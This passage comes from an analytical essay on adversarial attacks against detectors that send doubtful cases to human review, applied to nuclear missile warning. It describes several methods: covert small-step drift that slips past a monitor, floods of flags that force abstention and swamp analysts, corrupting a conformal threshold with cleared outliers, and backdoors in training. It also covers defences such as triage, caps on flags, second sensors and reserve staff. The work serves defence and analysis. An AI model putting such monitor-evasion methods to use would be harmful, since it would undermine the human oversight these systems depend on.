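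Arunkumar and colleagues tested this on 10,196 stretches of data from 100 simulated aircraft engines. Their covert attacker knew the limits and stayed within them. Under a monitor that only checked whether estimates fell in a fixed range, this attacker could make a healthy engine seem to need immediate maintenance in 52.9% of cases. ConfGuard cut that to 4.6%, and cut the share of failing engines that the attacker could pass off as safe from 15.1% to zero. It flagged only 2.7% of ordinary readings. A more patient attacker still succeeded in 63.8% of cases with healthy engines by moving the estimate in small steps. ConfGuard accepted each step, which shifted the record it used to judge the next.

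Arunkumar and colleagues then reversed the attack, searching for alterations that would make the score as high as possible. ConfGuard abstained on 96.1% of inputs. It ordered nothing wrong, but human planners had to decide almost everything. At $45 a review, that costs about $43 per decision, compared with $6.90 for the whole system in normal use. They offer no defence. They attribute the problem to sending doubtful cases to people, but they would keep doing so because uncertain decisions still have to be handled somehow.

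ConfGuard is much better than the fixed range at stopping covert attacks, but a buyer might wrongly assume that it also resists flooding. An attacker can easily trigger flags by breaking the physical rule that makes ConfGuard hard to fool.

### Four analysts and 200 tracks

All of these attackers altered inputs that would have arrived anyway. This limits the damage in missile warning, where traffic is light. A system that receives 6,500 tracks a month gets about nine an hour. If an attacker forced abstention on 96% of them, the crew would receive fewer than nine flags an hour.

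Suppose four analysts review flags and each flag takes one analyst three minutes. They can clear 80 an hour, or about 13 in ten minutes, so nine flags an hour would take up about a ninth of their time. The average review time per track would rise from 9 seconds, at a 5% flag rate, to nearly three minutes, but the analysts would still have time to spare. The harm would come later, after the crew had dismissed more than 6,000 flags in a month and come to expect that most flags can be dismissed.

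The table covers a burst of extra tracks, assuming that one flag in the burst is a real missile and that analysts review the flags in random order.

| Flags arriving at once | Time to clear them all | Chance of reviewing the missile within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 minutes | 100% |
| 27 | 20 minutes | 49% |
| 50 | 38 minutes | 27% |
| 200 | 150 minutes | 7% |

The average workload formula leaves this out because it counts the amount of work but not when operators must do it. Operators can easily review 27 flags in a morning if they are spread out, but if the flags all arrive together, they halve the chance of finding the missile in time.

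The order of review matters too. If analysts review flags in order of arrival, an attacker can fill the queue before launching, and the missile's flag waits two and a half hours. If they review the newest first, the attacker can launch and then flood the queue. Random order gives a 7% chance of reviewing the missile's flag in time, but the attacker can't lower it by changing the timing.

Clearing 200 flags in ten minutes would take 60 analysts. Four analysts who cut each review to 30 seconds could look at 80 flags, which raises the chance of reaching the missile to 40%. But a hurried analyst is more likely to dismiss it. If the people who review flags also release ordinary missile reports, a flood can also delay the report on a missile that the classifier labelled correctly and did not flag.

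Faking an attack on a computer network costs almost nothing, but flooding a missile warning system with physical feints is harder. An infrared satellite builds a track only from something that is hot enough to see and lasts long enough to follow, so each feint costs money and leaves evidence. An intruder in the data network could add false tracks much more cheaply. In 1979, test data put more than 200 false missiles on American displays, but a comparison with the sensors exposed them within minutes. The same comparison would expose tracks inserted after the satellites' data reached the ground.

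Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, found a related limit when they modelled floods of feints against industrial control rooms. In their example, an attacker keeps trying wrong passwords at a nuclear power plant while slowly changing the reactor's temperature, so that the login alerts hide the temperature alert. In their simulations, the most damaging floods took more of the attacker's resources than they were worth, which they call the attacker's dilemma. A state about to start a nuclear war would weigh that trade-off differently, so the dilemma applies more to peacetime harassment than to cover for a first strike.

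### Noticing the flood

Arunkumar and colleagues argue that forcing the monitor to abstain is easy to notice, so the attacker loses the secrecy that makes a covert attack dangerous. They add that engineers know how often the monitor abstains on ordinary inputs, so a much higher rate is evidence of an attack. They have not tested an alarm based on this rate.

Such an alarm would be easy to build for a sudden flood. At a 5% false positive rate, ordinary tracks produce about one flag every two hours. If flags arrived independently, five within ten minutes would happen by chance about once in 200 years.

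Solar glare and satellite faults produce clusters of flags, and a detector can also cause clusters itself. An early version of ConfGuard, with a memory of only five readings, flagged 14% of ordinary readings instead of the intended 5%. It left rejected readings out of its record, so when an engine's estimate really had changed, it compared the next readings with an outdated record and rejected those too. Arunkumar and colleagues cut the rate to 3.4% by setting the tolerance on whole engine histories instead of single readings.

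A slow trickle of extra flags is harder to notice than a flood. One extra flag a day adds 30 to a monthly total of 325, and chance moves that total by about 18 in a typical month. Somebody would have to track the count for most of a year, and know how it varies with the seasons, to be confident that it had risen. At a stricter threshold that flags 0.1% of ordinary tracks, the same extra flags would raise the monthly total from about 7 to about 37, which would be easy to notice. A low rate of false flags on ordinary days therefore makes it harder for an attacker to wear down the crew unnoticed.

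A trickle can also corrupt the threshold if engineers update it with recent tracks that the crew judged harmless. Suppose a conformal detector is set to flag one ordinary track in 1,000, so it flags a new track only if it scores higher than all 999 on file. If an attacker causes one extremely strange track, and the crew correctly clears it and adds it to the file, the detector will no longer flag any track less strange than that one. At a 5% false positive rate, the attacker would need about 50 such tracks. Engineers can prevent this by keeping flagged tracks out of the file, or by relying on a fixed reserve of ordinary examples as Balachandran did. But then a harmless new phenomenon will keep raising flags until somebody decides that it is safe to add.

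Operators who notice a burst of flags still have to work out whether it came from deliberate interference, glare, or a real attack with a new type of missile. The chance that a burst is deliberate is much higher in a crisis. Suppose glare and faults cause two bursts a year, which is about a 4% chance in any week. If the chance of a deliberate burst is 1 in 10,000 in a quiet week and 1 in 100 in a week of crisis, then a burst has about a 1 in 400 chance of being deliberate in the quiet week and a 1 in 5 chance in the crisis.

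Officers who conclude that somebody is interfering with their warning system may suspect that an enemy wants to blind them before an attack. Russian officers had a similar worry in 1995, when they thought a single rocket might be about to explode in front of their radar. Arunkumar and colleagues find it reassuring that a flood of flags in a factory would be easy to notice, but in a nuclear warning system, such an obvious flood could push a frightened government to put its forces on alert, even if the sun caused it.

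A flood of flags could also come from someone other than the apparent attacker. Patton and colleagues describe an attacker who forges the source of an alarm so that one party seems to be attacking another. This would be most dangerous between two nuclear-armed states that already expect the worst of each other. An alarm on the flag rate should therefore bring in more analysts and warn command posts that the infrared picture is unreliable, but it should not by itself change the readiness of any weapon. That advice will be hard to follow, because the officers who receive the warning will know that it might mean an attack.

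### Deciding which flags to review first

Analysts who can't review every flag could review the most important ones first. In the 200-flag example, random order puts about 100 feints ahead of the missile on average, and the analysts reach it after about 75 minutes. If software could rank the missile ahead of a given feint 90% of the time, an average of 20 feints would still precede it, and the analysts would finish with it after about 18 minutes. At 99%, they would reach it in their first round.

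Flags should be ranked by each object's speed and heading rather than by the detector's own score, because the attacker can make feints look stranger than the missile. An object that is not moving like a missile towards defended territory can wait, and the attacker would have to build something close to a missile to match that motion. The attacker could still study the ranking software, since it would also be a model.

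Huang and Zhu propose a method of this kind, in which software learns from an operator's past reviews which categories of alert to make less noticeable, so that the operator can finish reviewing one alert before the next interrupts. In simulation it reduced the risk from floods by up to 20%. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021), an earlier paper on the same approach, reports that risk was lowest when operators deliberately ignored some alerts. The reasoning applies to a warning crew, since 13 careful reviews are more useful than 200 glances. But the software learns from reviews whose results somebody can check, and a warning crew has no record of floods that concealed a missile. A 20% reduction would also be small compared with the 93% chance that the crew doesn't reach the missile within ten minutes.

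A simpler method is to limit how many flags reach the analysts. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that slow systems down instead of fooling them, and recommends limiting the work that enters a time-consuming stage. Limiting the results that leave the stage is too late, because the system has already done the work. Here the time-consuming stage is human review, so the system might send the analysts no more than 13 flags every ten minutes.

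In a burst of 200, the other 187 should stay on the screen, marked as unreviewed, and the system should report their number up the chain of command. Hiding them could hide the missile, and treating them all as threats would cause 187 false alarms. Gu and colleagues add that whether an overload becomes a failure depends partly on what the system does with late answers. In missile warning, an answer that arrives late may be useless.

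Checking flags against a second sensor before sending them to a person would help more, because feints that fool an infrared satellite may not appear on radar. If radar ruled out 190 of 200 flags, four analysts could review the remaining ten in under ten minutes. But they would first have to wait several minutes for the missile to rise into the radar's view, so the whole process would take about half the flight time of a land-based missile. It would probably finish too late against a submarine-launched missile, and radar might rule out a real low-flying missile along with the feints.

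ConfGuard shows why the second check needs evidence that the attacker has not touched. Another of its safeguards rejects any maintenance order from the language model that breaks a fixed rule. People had to handle 46% of ordinary decisions when every rejected order went straight to them, and 8% when the language model first got one chance to correct itself. But the fixed rule used the same life estimate that a sensor attack corrupts. In some attacked cases the language model had cautiously ordered an inspection, and the safeguard made it switch to the order the attacker wanted. Sensor attacks succeeded 12% of the time with the retry and 8% without it. Running flagged tracks through a second infrared classifier would similarly reduce the crew's load, but might also wrongly clear the missile.

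### Training and reserves

Montreuil and colleagues propose a defence called SARD, which trains the rejector to keep choosing the same expert when somebody alters the input. Ordinary training penalises the rejector for sending an input to the wrong expert. SARD adds a penalty based on how much the worst small alteration can change its preferences among the experts. On CIFAR-100, SARD raised the system's accuracy from 17.2% to 49.8% under the general attack, and from 13.4% to 64.8% under the attack that steers pictures to the weakest expert. It lowered accuracy without an attack from 72.8% to 67.0%. On a task of finding objects in photographs, it barely reduced performance in normal use and kept most of that performance under attack.

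The loss of nearly six points on CIFAR-100 would apply every day, even without an attack. Montreuil and colleagues also designed both the attack and the defence, and given the history of detectors, it seems wise to wait for a test against somebody else's attack. More importantly, hardening only resists small alterations to inputs that the system would otherwise handle. It could stop an attacker from altering ordinary glare just enough to get it flagged, but it can't help when the feints are strange, because a good detector ought to flag those.

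Defences against poisoned training are weaker. Lorenz and colleagues tested three that other researchers had designed to find backdoors that cause wrong labels. Two detected nothing. The third, which removes the parts of the network least active on ordinary pictures, raised the certified share of marked digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for unmarked digits. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the full load, and that designers should look for guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain.

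The four analysts in the example could meet that standard for ordinary traffic. A burst of 200 tracks would require 60, on duty at every hour, for an event that may never happen. It would be more realistic to keep a reserve of people who normally do other work, can start reviewing flags within a minute or two, and are separate from the crew that releases missile reports. A flood could then delay the review of flagged tracks without delaying the report on a missile that the classifier had recognised. In a crisis, commanders could put the reserve on duty before any flood began, which is less provocative than most other steps they might take.

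There is one argument that a detector can never make things worse. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) analyses a classifier that faces people who manipulate what it observes. It proves for a simple one-dimensional case that the option to abstain never harms a decision-maker who uses it optimally, however large the penalty for abstaining. Intuitively, a decision-maker who would lose by abstaining can choose never to do it. By the same argument, a crew overwhelmed by flags can switch the detector off and be no worse off than a crew that never had one.

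The crew would have to know when a flood of flags justified switching the detector off. With 200 flags and four analysts, they still have a 7% chance of finding a disguised missile within ten minutes if the detector is on, and no chance if it is off and the classifier's "harmless" label stands. Switching it off is better only if the flood keeps the same people from more valuable work, such as releasing reports on missiles that the classifier has recognised. An attacker trying to wear down the crew also wants them to switch it off. Commanders could decide in peacetime who may raise the flagging threshold, for how long, and who must be told, so that a tired night shift doesn't raise it and leave it there.
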